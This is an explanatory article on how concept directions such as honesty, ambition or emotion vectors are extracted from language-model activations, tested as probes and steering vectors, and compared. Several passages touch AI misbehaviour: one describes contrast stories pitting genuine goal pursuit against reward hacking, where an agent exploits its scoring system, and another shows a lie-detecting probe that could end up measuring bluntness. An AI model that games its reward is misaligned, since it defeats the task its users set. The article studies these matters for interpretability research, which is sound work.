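# Concept Directions in Language Models: How They Are Extracted, Tested and Compared Across Models

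## What a concept direction is

A concept direction is a list of numbers that researchers take to stand for a human concept, such as honesty or fear, inside a language model. The model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Texts that involve a given concept often produce numbers that differ from those of other texts in a roughly consistent way, and the direction is that difference. Researchers use it to detect the concept while a model processes text, or to alter what the model writes. They also use the terms concept vector, feature direction, persona vector and emotion vector.

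Before subtracting anything, someone has to decide which texts count as honest or fearful. That decision is harder than the arithmetic, which is mostly easy.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example. A tokenizer replaces the word with its number in the vocabulary, say 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that might begin with 0.41 and end with 0.97. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "loan". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (perhaps "sleeps"), appends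 it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and concludes that the model's components have no other channel between layers. Researchers usually look for concept directions in the residual stream because anything a late layer takes from an early one has to pass through it.

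An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. Just as two numbers can specify a point on a sheet of paper, an activation specifies a point in a space with one dimension per number. Activations in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, have 1,600 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues give a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each token has an activation at every layer, so GPT-3, which has 96 layers, produces 96,000 activations for a text of a thousand tokens. Anyone who wants a single activation to represent a text must therefore choose a layer and either a token or an average over tokens.

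Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that connect to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so the individual entries have no special status. There is therefore little reason to look for a concept such as fear in a single entry. A better candidate is a particular weighted combination of all the entries, which is a direction in the space.

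### Scoring a text and changing an output

In a model with two numbers per activation, the direction (0.6, 0.8) might represent fear. Its length is 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Projecting an activation onto this direction means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, so the activation (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The result is how far the activation extends along the direction, and Braun treats it as a continuous measure of how strongly the concept is present.

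| Text | Activation | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened, A | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Frightened, B | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Calm, C | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Calm, D | (1, 0.5) | 1 |

A direction used this way is a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) dates the first probes in language research to 2015. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that take readings in many places at once without disturbing what they measure.

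Probes are usually graded by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The table gives four such pairs. Text A, at 5, scores higher than both calm texts. Text B, at 2, scores higher than D but lower than C. The text with the concept scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC even when nobody knows what score should set off an alarm.

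Cosine similarity compares two vectors with each other. Project as before, then divide by both lengths, so that only the angle remains:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5, is 24 / 25 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. It is 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are perpendicular, and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions. Doubling the length of either vector doesn't change their cosine similarity.

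Two random directions on a flat sheet of paper can form any angle, but in 1,600 dimensions the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.025 (one divided by the square root of 1,600). A cosine of 0.2, though small, is therefore far beyond chance, while a cosine near zero shows very little. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in such spaces, which weakened some earlier evidence that models keep unrelated concepts separate.

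The other use of a direction is steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model generates text. For example, calm text C has the activation (5, 0). Adding twice the fear direction, (1.2, 1.6), changes the activation to (6.2, 1.6) and raises its projection from 3 to 5, the same as the most fearful text in the table. The remaining layers then compute from the changed activation. If the direction corresponds to fear, the output should become fearful.

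*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early method. The researchers ran the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracted one activation from the other, multiplied the difference by a strength, and added the result to the input of one layer. They chose the strength and the layer by trial, and the middle layers worked best. The method needs no retraining.

Success at one of these uses does not imply success at the other. A high AUROC shows that the concept can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%, because they rearranged the pixels into a form that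 a simple classifier could handle better.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions is an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form is that some concepts correspond approximately to directions, and its strong form is that all or nearly all of them do. Lewis Smith drew this distinction in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and called the weak form well supported and the strong form "much more speculative".

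The idea is older than today's language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a small network to predict words in broadcast news and then examined the vector it had learned for each word. The difference between "apple" and "apples" was about the same as the difference between "car" and "cars". More famously, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was very close to "queen". They wrote 8,000 grammatical puzzles of the form "good is to better as rough is to what?", computed "better" minus "good" plus "rough", and took the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. The best vectors got almost 40% right, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing, even though the network had not been trained to do analogies.

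According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reached 75% on analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. How linear the vectors looked depended a good deal on which relations the test covered.

Word vectors of this kind are also limited because each word gets a single vector whatever the sentence around it. To find concepts like honesty, which is not a property of a word, researchers had to look at the activations inside networks. Alain and Bengio studied activations in an image-recognition network called ResNet-50, fitting a linear classifier at successive layers. The error in naming the picture's category fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, since they receive all of it through those layers, but the information becomes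 easier to extract with a linear classifier.

Their probes predicted the categories that the network had trained on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose the concept. To define "striped", the user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary, which they called a concept activation vector. Some of their concepts were defined using only 30 images from a search engine. They then measured the share of zebra photographs for which a small push along the "striped" vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".

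The same paper contains two early warnings about concept vectors. First, any set of images yields a vector, even a random one, so the team refitted each concept many times (typically 500) against fresh random photographs and discarded concepts whose results were inconsistent. Second, when the team used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the chief executives in the example images wore suits and ties.

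By 2023 "linear representation" had come to mean several things at once. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three readings:

- **Subspace.** The differences between matched pairs, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", all lie along a common line.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read off the value of the concept, for example the probability that the next word will be French.
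- **Intervention.** Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone, so that the output switches to French without switching from a man to a woman.

Park and colleagues proved that the three fit together for concepts that matched pairs can define, provided angles are measured with a suitable inner product, which they call the causal inner product. The proofs cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, so the result is narrower than its reputation suggests. Most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, and the reason is still an open problem. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the hypothesis is a family of separate claims, in which a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects that happen to have the same number of entries.

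The strong form has not held up well. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. No single direction can capture a circle, because projecting it onto a line gives some days on opposite sides nearly the same score. Other studies found that models arrange numbers along a spiral. Yao and colleagues would still call the circle linear in a looser sense because it lies in a plane, but describing a plane takes two directions. A more demanding version of the strong form also requires directions to stay fixed across contexts and never interfere with each other, and Braun considers it almost certainly false.

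Interference is hard to avoid because a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more concepts than that must let some of them overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore treat storing concepts along directions and recovering them with a linear probe as separate claims. Overlap also matters when computing a direction from examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) accepts that the evidence for linear concepts is overwhelming, but cautions that a direction computed from a limited set of examples may be contaminated by whatever else tends to occur in them.

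The weak form is probably true, but it is too easy to defend. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute it, since a defender can always reply that the concept in question was not among the "some". They want researchers to make a claim about one model, one layer, one concept and one body of texts, and to state whether they are claiming that the information is present or that the model uses it.

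Their survey includes a case in which the result depended on how the concept was defined. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello. They first fitted linear probes to tell white stones from black, which were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. The model represented the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move rather than as black and white. A researcher who had tested only black and white would have reported that the linear representation hypothesis failed.

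### Why researchers compare models

All of these findings concern particular models. Lee and colleagues observe that a physicist can count on the universe being the same tomorrow, whereas a language model goes out of date, and evidence from it does not guarantee anything about a successor with different data or architecture. A deception probe for a model that nobody will run next year is of limited use unless something about it carries over to other models. Whether such things carry over was still a fairly open question when Sharkey and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, and the great majority of the work they surveyed had looked at just three families of models. The conjecture that different networks learn similar features is known as the universality hypothesis, and testing it requires comparing networks.

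There is a scientific motive as well. If models from different developers turned out to arrange fear, anger and calm in the same pattern, the pattern would be unlikely to be an accident of one training run. (It might still come from the text that the models have in common.)

Concept directions from two models cannot be compared entry by entry. The models' activations may have different numbers of entries. Even when the numbers match, each model's activation space could be rotated in any way without changing the model's behaviour, so entry 512 in one has no particular relation to entry 512 in the other. The cosine similarity between the two models' fear directions is therefore meaningless without a way to relate the two spaces.

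Researchers first define the concept by choosing texts and labelling them as with or without it. They then compute a direction from the activations those texts produce, and test it on new texts as a probe, a steering vector or both. Finally, they compare it with directions from other models. A close match between models does not correct a mistake in choosing or labelling the texts. If the example texts for "CEO" often mention pinstripes, two models may yield closely matching directions that both represent pinstripes rather than CEOs.

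## Turning an abstract concept into contrasting examples

The "CEO" vector picked out pinstripes because of the photographs used to compute it; nobody had to write down that chief executives wear suits. Text works the same way. To get a direction for ambition, a researcher collects a contrast set, which consists of one group of texts with ambition in them and one group without. The calculation uses only the texts, not the label "ambition", so whoever chooses them defines the concept, deliberately or not. A study's operational definition of ambition is the whole procedure that settles what counts as ambition, including the written definition, the examples, the labels and any model used as a judge.

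Two studies can name the same concept but use different operational definitions of it. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender. One team tested whether a direction turns masculine nouns such as "king" into feminine ones such as "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences about asking a nurse a question. There is no particular reason to expect the two teams' directions to match.

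### Ambition, envy and a library of old books

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how its contrast sets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy were built.

The researchers first drafted a definition of each concept. They then asked a language model, without showing it the draft, for texts with and without the concept, and each researcher relabelled the texts by hand, using both the draft and their intuition. This exposed features that they were using but had not written down. They added those features to the definition, deleted others that turned out not to matter, and repeated the process two or three times. They ended up defining ambition as a character's wish to reach a goal, a result or a higher status through effort, skill or courage, and envy as resentment or discontent at another's apparent advantage, which the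 envious person lacks and wants.

These definitions are sensible, but they exclude some cases. Someone who longs to win the lottery is not ambitious by this standard, since buying a ticket takes no skill or courage and hardly any effort. The team also instructed the generating model to show ambition "in a positive way". They meant to exclude texts about people who lack ambition, but the instruction may also have excluded texts about harmful ambition, such as Macbeth's.

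The obvious next step would be to ask a model for some ambitious texts and some unambitious ones. The trouble is that the ambitious ones might come out longer or livelier, and the direction would then partly measure length or liveliness (a nuisance attribute, in the jargon). To prevent this, the team took random passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books. A model threw out fragments and passages that were not about people, which left 30,000 templates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then imitated the sentence structure of each template twice, once with the concept and once without it:

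| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| Template | "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision. |
| With ambition | "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently. |
| Without ambition | "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty. |

The example about Sarah is debatable. The setting changed every five examples, from the workplace to sport, then politics and others, so that ambition would not become tied to one setting.

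Models do not always write what people ask for, so the team gave GPT-4o each text with the concept's definition and had it label whether the text implied the concept. They adjusted the labelling prompt until GPT-4o agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 texts per concept. For ambition, four people labelled 397 texts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then discarded the texts over which people had split or hesitated, leaving 360, and GPT-4o matched the human label on 98% of those. For envy it matched 93%. A single person labelled the texts for investigation and for democracy, and GPT-4o matched 92% of each. The 98% for ambition is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out the texts that people found hard to label, where a definition is most useful.

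The team then kept a pair only if GPT-4o had given its two texts opposite labels. They also removed pairs that named the concept, which they found by searching for word stems such as "ambit" and "aspir". The stem for envy was "env", which, if matched literally, would also remove pairs containing "envelope" or "environment". The filters left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

These precautions only partly removed the giveaways in the wording. The team averaged the vectors that Llama-3-8B assigns to words before any layer has put them in context, and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. It identified ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for a probe on the last token at the final layer. So even with "ambition" and "aspire" removed, a classifier can usually detect ambition from word choice alone. This may be unavoidable, because ambitious people do talk about milestones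 and mediocrity, but a direction computed from short texts like these could depend a good deal on vocabulary.

The most consequential choice is that the instructions require the texts without ambition to be unrelated to it and not to show its opposite. A story about a man who has given up on everything therefore belongs in neither group.

### Making the model act out a trait

Sentences about Jake are enough for studying ambition as a topic, but to study whether a model is itself sycophantic or selfish, the texts should be ones the model wrote. Runjin Chen and colleagues built their persona vectors (2025) on this idea, and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reused the procedure for ten personality traits.

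A person writes a short description of a trait, and a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, expands it into five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric. In each pair, one prompt brings the trait out and the other suppresses it. The studied model answers twenty of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers record its activations as it replies. The two groups of replies are the contrast set. The researchers keep the other twenty questions for validation, where GPT-4.1-mini uses the rubric to score the answers from 0 to 100.

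Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a close variant to study altruism. They described altruistic replies as ones that stress benefiting other people, often to the speaker's disadvantage and with nothing expected in return. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas from this description, on topics such as giving to charity and helping coworkers. They then combined each dilemma with five prefixes that encourage altruism and five that discourage it, for 500 combinations. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply for altruism, and Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and its counterpart less than 50. This threshold is also part of their working definition of altruism, and a pair scored 55 and 45 counts as much as one scored 95 and 5.

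Trait descriptions deserve a closer reading than they usually get, because they can include qualities other than the trait they name. Feng and colleagues describe a "careless" personality as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation, all of which can be desirable. Their "self-interested" person is competitive, but also sceptical, direct and fond of straightforward communication, so a model could score highly on that vector by being frank.

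Another weakness is that a model told to answer selfishly may be in a different state from one that does so without being told, and the procedure samples only the first case. Giving the model an instruction for both groups of replies helps, because subtracting one group's average from the other's largely cancels whatever the groups have in common.

### Two million stories for $500

Both procedures take some work for each new concept. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) reduced the human work to writing a sentence or two per concept. Their collection, Feature Stories, contains contrast sets for 1,036 concepts that matter for AI safety.

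Every concept in it comes with a named opposite, its antagonist, and a short note on the difference between them. The note for genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (collecting the reward for a task without doing the task) describes one agent that works towards the intended objective and another that exploits the scoring system. The question, according to the note, is "whether one actually solves the problem or just appears to". A language model receives the pair and the note, writes a setup with a protagonist and some fixed circumstances, and then writes two stories from that setup, one for each side. The characters and the course of events stay the same in both stories, much as sentence structure did in the Gutenberg templates.

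The team repeated this in five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, including diaries, fables, news reports and memos. With ten setups for each combination and two generating models, this made 5 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, or 2,072,000 in all. This cost about $500, or $0.48 a pair. The stories tend to illustrate the concept without naming it. For the median pair, none of the 2,000 stories contains the name of the side it illustrates.

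Contrast sets used to be rare because they were expensive, but at 48 cents, cost is hardly an obstacle. Checking them by hand is harder to scale. Abdelwahab and colleagues were able to have people label a few hundred texts for each of four concepts, but doing the same for 1,036 pairs would take several hundred thousand labels.

### Honesty compared with what?

Scherbakov and colleagues define a direction by a pair of contrasting examples rather than by the word for the concept. An example shows why. Ana asks her friend Ben what he thought of her first novel, which bored him.

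In a pair of stories contrasting honesty with deception, Ben might say in one that he was bored and in the other that he loved it, because he wants to meet her agent. In a pair contrasting honesty with tact, the honest Ben again says that he was bored, probably more harshly, since the writer needs him to stand out from the tactful Ben. The tactful Ben says truthfully that the second half held his attention better than the first, so neither Ben lies in this pair.

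Some invented numbers show what happens to the direction. Suppose that a model's activations had only two entries, one that rises with the truth of what a speaker says and one that rises with bluntness. In the first contrast set, the honest stories average (4, 2) and the deceptive ones (0, 2). The difference is (4, 0), which is all truth and no bluntness. In the second set, the honest stories average (4, 5) and the tactful ones (3, 1), so the difference is (1, 4), which is mostly bluntness. The cosine similarity of these two "honesty" directions is 4 / (4 × √17), or about 0.24. Scaled to length 1, they give four new replies the following scores:

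| Reply | Activation | Honesty against deception | Honesty against tact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle truth | (4, 1) | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Blunt truth | (4, 5) | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Gentle lie | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Blunt lie | (0, 5) | 0.0 | 4.9 |

A blunt lie scores as far more honest than a gentle truth on the second direction, so using that direction to monitor a model for lying would measure how blunt the model is instead.

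Something similar seems to happen in practice. Scherbakov and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether eating vegetables is enjoyable. When they steered it towards "directness", it replied that it is not, and that vegetables are a biological necessity. When they steered it towards "indirectness", it called vegetables enjoyable, essential and potentially delightful. The pair was supposed to concern how openly one expresses an opinion, but the opinion itself changed. This is a single example, but it is what we would expect if the direct characters in the stories mostly had unwelcome things to say.

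Leaving out the opposite does not avoid the problem. If the other group consists of irrelevant texts, as it does for the four Gutenberg concepts, an "honesty" direction separates texts that bring up truthfulness from texts about baking bread. Lies also bring up truthfulness, but the contrast set contains none, so nobody can predict how the direction will score them. Earlier work on emotion stories instead compared each concept with the average of all the others. Scherbakov and colleagues object that most emotions on such a list are unpleasant, so "calm" against the rest will largely mean "pleasant", and its meaning will shift whenever someone edits the list. Comparing "calm" only with "anxious" avoids this dependence on the list.

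Using a named opposite also has a drawback, because it assumes that the two ideas lie at opposite ends of one line, which may not be true of altruism and selfishness. Sun and Zhang had their model play the dictator game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give away. The model gave $15 on average without steering, and as much as $55 when steered towards altruism. Steering the other way made it only slightly less generous, and a stronger push made it more generous again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that the model was already about as selfish by default as it was under selfish prompts, so steering could do little to make it more selfish.

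Feng and colleagues found that vectors for opposite traits, such as outgoing and solitary, point in strongly opposed directions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the opposition is partly built into the data. Each vector compares prompts that elicit a trait with prompts that suppress it, and a prompt that suppresses being outgoing will probably elicit solitary behavior.

### Black or white, mine or yours

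A clear definition can also be wrong for the model, as happened with a model trained on Othello. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any enemy discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to predict legal moves from 20 million random games. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", never the board itself.

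Li and colleagues tested whether the model represented the board anyway. They labelled each square black, white or empty and fitted linear probes to the activations. The probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A more flexible, non-linear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the model did represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

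In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. This change raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75% at best to over 99%.

The black-or-white probes, with their 75% accuracy, had apparently learned which squares were occupied but almost nothing about the colour of the pieces on them. Li and colleagues report that always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would therefore score about 76%.

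Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so the colour of a disc depends on two facts together: whether it is mine, and whose turn it is. Write +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and +1 for black's turn and −1 for white's. A disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe cannot compute this product from the two facts. With weights a and b and a constant c, it would have to give a positive score to both kinds of black disc:

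a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

Adding these shows that c must be positive. It would also have to give a negative score to both kinds of white disc:

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

Adding these shows that c must be negative. No probe can satisfy all four conditions, however clearly the model represents each fact separately.

In hindsight, "mine" is the natural label because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for a legal move depend on whose disc is whose, not on colour. Nanda and colleagues also confirmed that the model uses this representation. They changed the owner of a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the intervention.

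Finding the right label took a year and a second team, even for a game whose rules fit on one page. Honesty has no such rules from which researchers could work out, even in hindsight, which definition a model is likely to use. So when a probe for an abstract concept performs poorly, the model may lack the concept, or it may use a definition that the researchers did not consider.

### Who decides what counts

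Researchers chose the first Othello labels, but the final ones came, in a sense, from the model's own task. In studies of abstract concepts, several people and models usually contribute to the choice of labels.

| Study | Written definition | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelwahab and colleagues | Researchers, over two or three drafts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, checked against people |
| Feng and colleagues | A short description of each trait | The studied model, under prompts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The prompt behind each reply |
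| Scherbakov and colleagues | One or two sentences, drafted with the help of language models | Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The side each story was meant to illustrate |

People tend to write the definition of a concept themselves and have a language model generate the examples. The project page *Concept definitions* describes people writing definitions for 20 concepts and GPT-5 turning each one into five pairs of prompts and 200 questions. But a one-sentence definition leaves nearly all the details open, so the model chooses them. Sun and Zhang's description of altruism, for example, would cover dying for a stranger, but the dilemmas that Claude wrote were about charity, coworkers and volunteering. The resulting direction therefore represents something closer to being a good colleague.

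Two studies tested how much the choice of generator matters. Feng and colleagues replaced Claude with a far smaller open model and computed new vectors from its prompts. Steering with these vectors lowered the average score on a personality test only from 9.60 to 8.93, still better than the 8.39 they report for prompting the model. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors from one generator's stories identified the concept in the other's almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. But the generator apparently affected the direction more than the language of the stories did. The cosine similarity between directions from the two generators was only about 0.87, compared with 0.95 between a direction from one language and a direction from the other four. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this difference, since each generator contributed 500 stories per side and each language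 only 200.

The arrangement becomes circular when one model fills several of these roles. GPT-4o both wrote and labelled the examples for ambition. If it associates ambition too closely with, perhaps, followers and milestones, that bias will shape both the texts and the labels, so the two will agree. Human labels limit this problem but cover only a small share of the data. The test set came from the same source, so high accuracy on it is weak evidence that the probes work on prose from other sources, as Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried their probes on 50 longer stories per concept, in which the concept appears in only two of 32 sentences. The ambition probe's output rose at the sentences labelled as showing ambition, but GPT-4o had written those stories and chosen the labels too.

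Adding more judges solves only part of this problem. Feng and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same replies, and the three largely agreed. Because they all followed the same protocol, their agreement shows that different models can apply the definition consistently, but not that the definition is a good one. The Feature Stories work improves on this by using a model from a different developer to judge the steered replies, but that model reads the same one-sentence notes as the storytellers.

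A better safeguard is a measurement that does not depend on the written definition. Sun and Zhang had one because their games involve money. They built a vector for forgiveness from a description that begins "Responses that emphasize giving second chances", and used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the training replies and to grade the results. Steering towards forgiveness raised the grades in a game where the model had to decide how much money to entrust to a partner who had previously betrayed it. The model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence but proposed sending only about $30 as a measured first step, and overall its choices became less forgiving as the steering grew stronger. The vector arguably did produce replies that emphasise forgiveness, as the description asked, so the steering would have looked successful from the grades alone.

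## Computing a direction from activations

Once the texts have labels, a computer can calculate a direction from their activations in minutes. Researchers still have to choose which tokens and layer to take the activations from and which formula to apply. Different choices can produce quite different directions from the same contrast set.

### Which tokens to read

A 300-word story produces roughly 400 activations at every layer, and the formulas below need one per text.

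In the models discussed here, a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token can reflect the whole text. This makes it a natural choice when a text leads up to an answer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) takes activations from the last token before the model judges whether an argument is valid. It groups the arguments by the model's verdicts instead of the correct ones, so the resulting direction represents the model's judgments of validity, including its mistakes.

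Scores along a direction can differ between tokens a short distance apart. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, scored conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions for various emotions. On eight test prompts, the scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, correlated at 0.87 with the scores of the reply. The scores at the punctuation mark ending the user's message correlated at 0.59 with those of the reply.

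For longer texts, most researchers average activations over tokens. The average depends less on the last word, but it dilutes a concept that appears in only a sentence or two. Scherbakov and colleagues leave out the first 50 tokens of each story because the concept may not be apparent yet. To detect environmental, social and governance topics, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tests the last token, the maximum and the average, and keeps whichever is most accurate on validation data.

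The text around the story also affects the direction slightly. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats, including bare text, a user's message and the assistant's reply, and computed directions from the story tokens alone. The average cosine between directions from two formats ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98. Directions for physical violence and for comforting barely changed. The directions that changed most were for how a reply is presented, such as verbosity or whether the model mentions its training.

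Whether the model is reading or writing may matter more. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares emotion vectors from the two situations. In SmolLM2, the average cosine between vectors for different emotions was 0.67 for reading and 0.36 for writing, so writing seemed to separate the emotions more. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) confirms that the two methods disagree, but traces part of the gap to settings within the writing method and to numerical precision. It concludes that the advantage of writing may hold only for particular settings.

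### Which layer to read

A common way to choose a layer is to compute the direction at every layer and see where it separates the two groups best. The distance between the group averages is not enough by itself, because activations tend to grow with depth. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, divides it by the typical spread within the groups:

S = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(average of the two groups' total variances)

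Here μ₊ is the average activation over texts with the concept, and μ₋ is the average over texts without it. Scherbakov and colleagues used AUROC on new stories instead. The best layers were layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 22 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. That depth is a reasonable default, but it doesn't suit every model. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where the main axis of variation among emotion vectors matched human ratings of pleasantness. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the model and passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32, almost exactly two-thirds of the way through. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then declined, so a layer two-thirds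 of the way through would have been well past the peak.

Directions with the same label can also represent different things at different layers. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a cheerful message from someone who had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and said their pain was gone. In early layers, the "terrified" score did not differ systematically between the two doses, because the digits 1 and 8 are equally unemotional. In later layers, the score was higher for the 8,000 mg overdose. An early "terrified" direction seems to reflect the emotional tone of the words, while a late one seems to reflect what the situation means for the reply.

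A concept's direction can change substantially between layers. Henry computed mean differences for 17 concepts in 29 models, found the range of layers around each peak in separation, and compared the directions at the first and last layers of that range. Their average cosine similarity was 0.285, whereas sampling noise alone would have left it at about 0.97.

Waiting until the direction has settled does not seem to help in itself, because later layers did better whether or not the direction had just settled. Directions taken just after the stretch did better than those taken at the peak in 341 of 493 comparisons. But when Henry compared them with directions from other layers at a similar depth, they did better in only 263 of 493, which is no better than chance.

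Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found that the pattern of angles among 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B was nearly identical from layer 27 to layer 34 of 46. This is compatible with the previous finding, because directions can rotate together from layer to layer and keep the same angles between them. Anyone studying how emotions relate to one another can therefore use almost any layer in that range, but a direction computed at one layer may not work at another.

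### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest formula is the mean difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference in means needs no fitting, and its sign is known because it points from the mean activation of the texts without the concept towards the mean of those with it. The method assumes that everything apart from the concept averages out between the two groups.

Matching the texts in pairs makes the groups more alike but doesn't change this formula, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the averages.

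Some concepts have no obvious opposite, in which case researchers can subtract an average over many concepts. For K concepts with equally many texts, the direction for concept c is

v_c = μ_c − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_K) / K

This is more closely related to the mean difference than it looks. The overall average includes concept c itself, and separating out that share gives

v_c = (1 − 1/K) × (μ_c − average of the other concepts)

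This vector is therefore the mean difference between c and all the other concepts, slightly shortened. The formula assumes that the other concepts make a sensible background. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) similarly recommends subtracting the average of the full dataset for kinds of reasoning that lack a matched counterpart. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses a background of 50 words, such as "jackets" and "gondolas", to obtain a direction for "dust".

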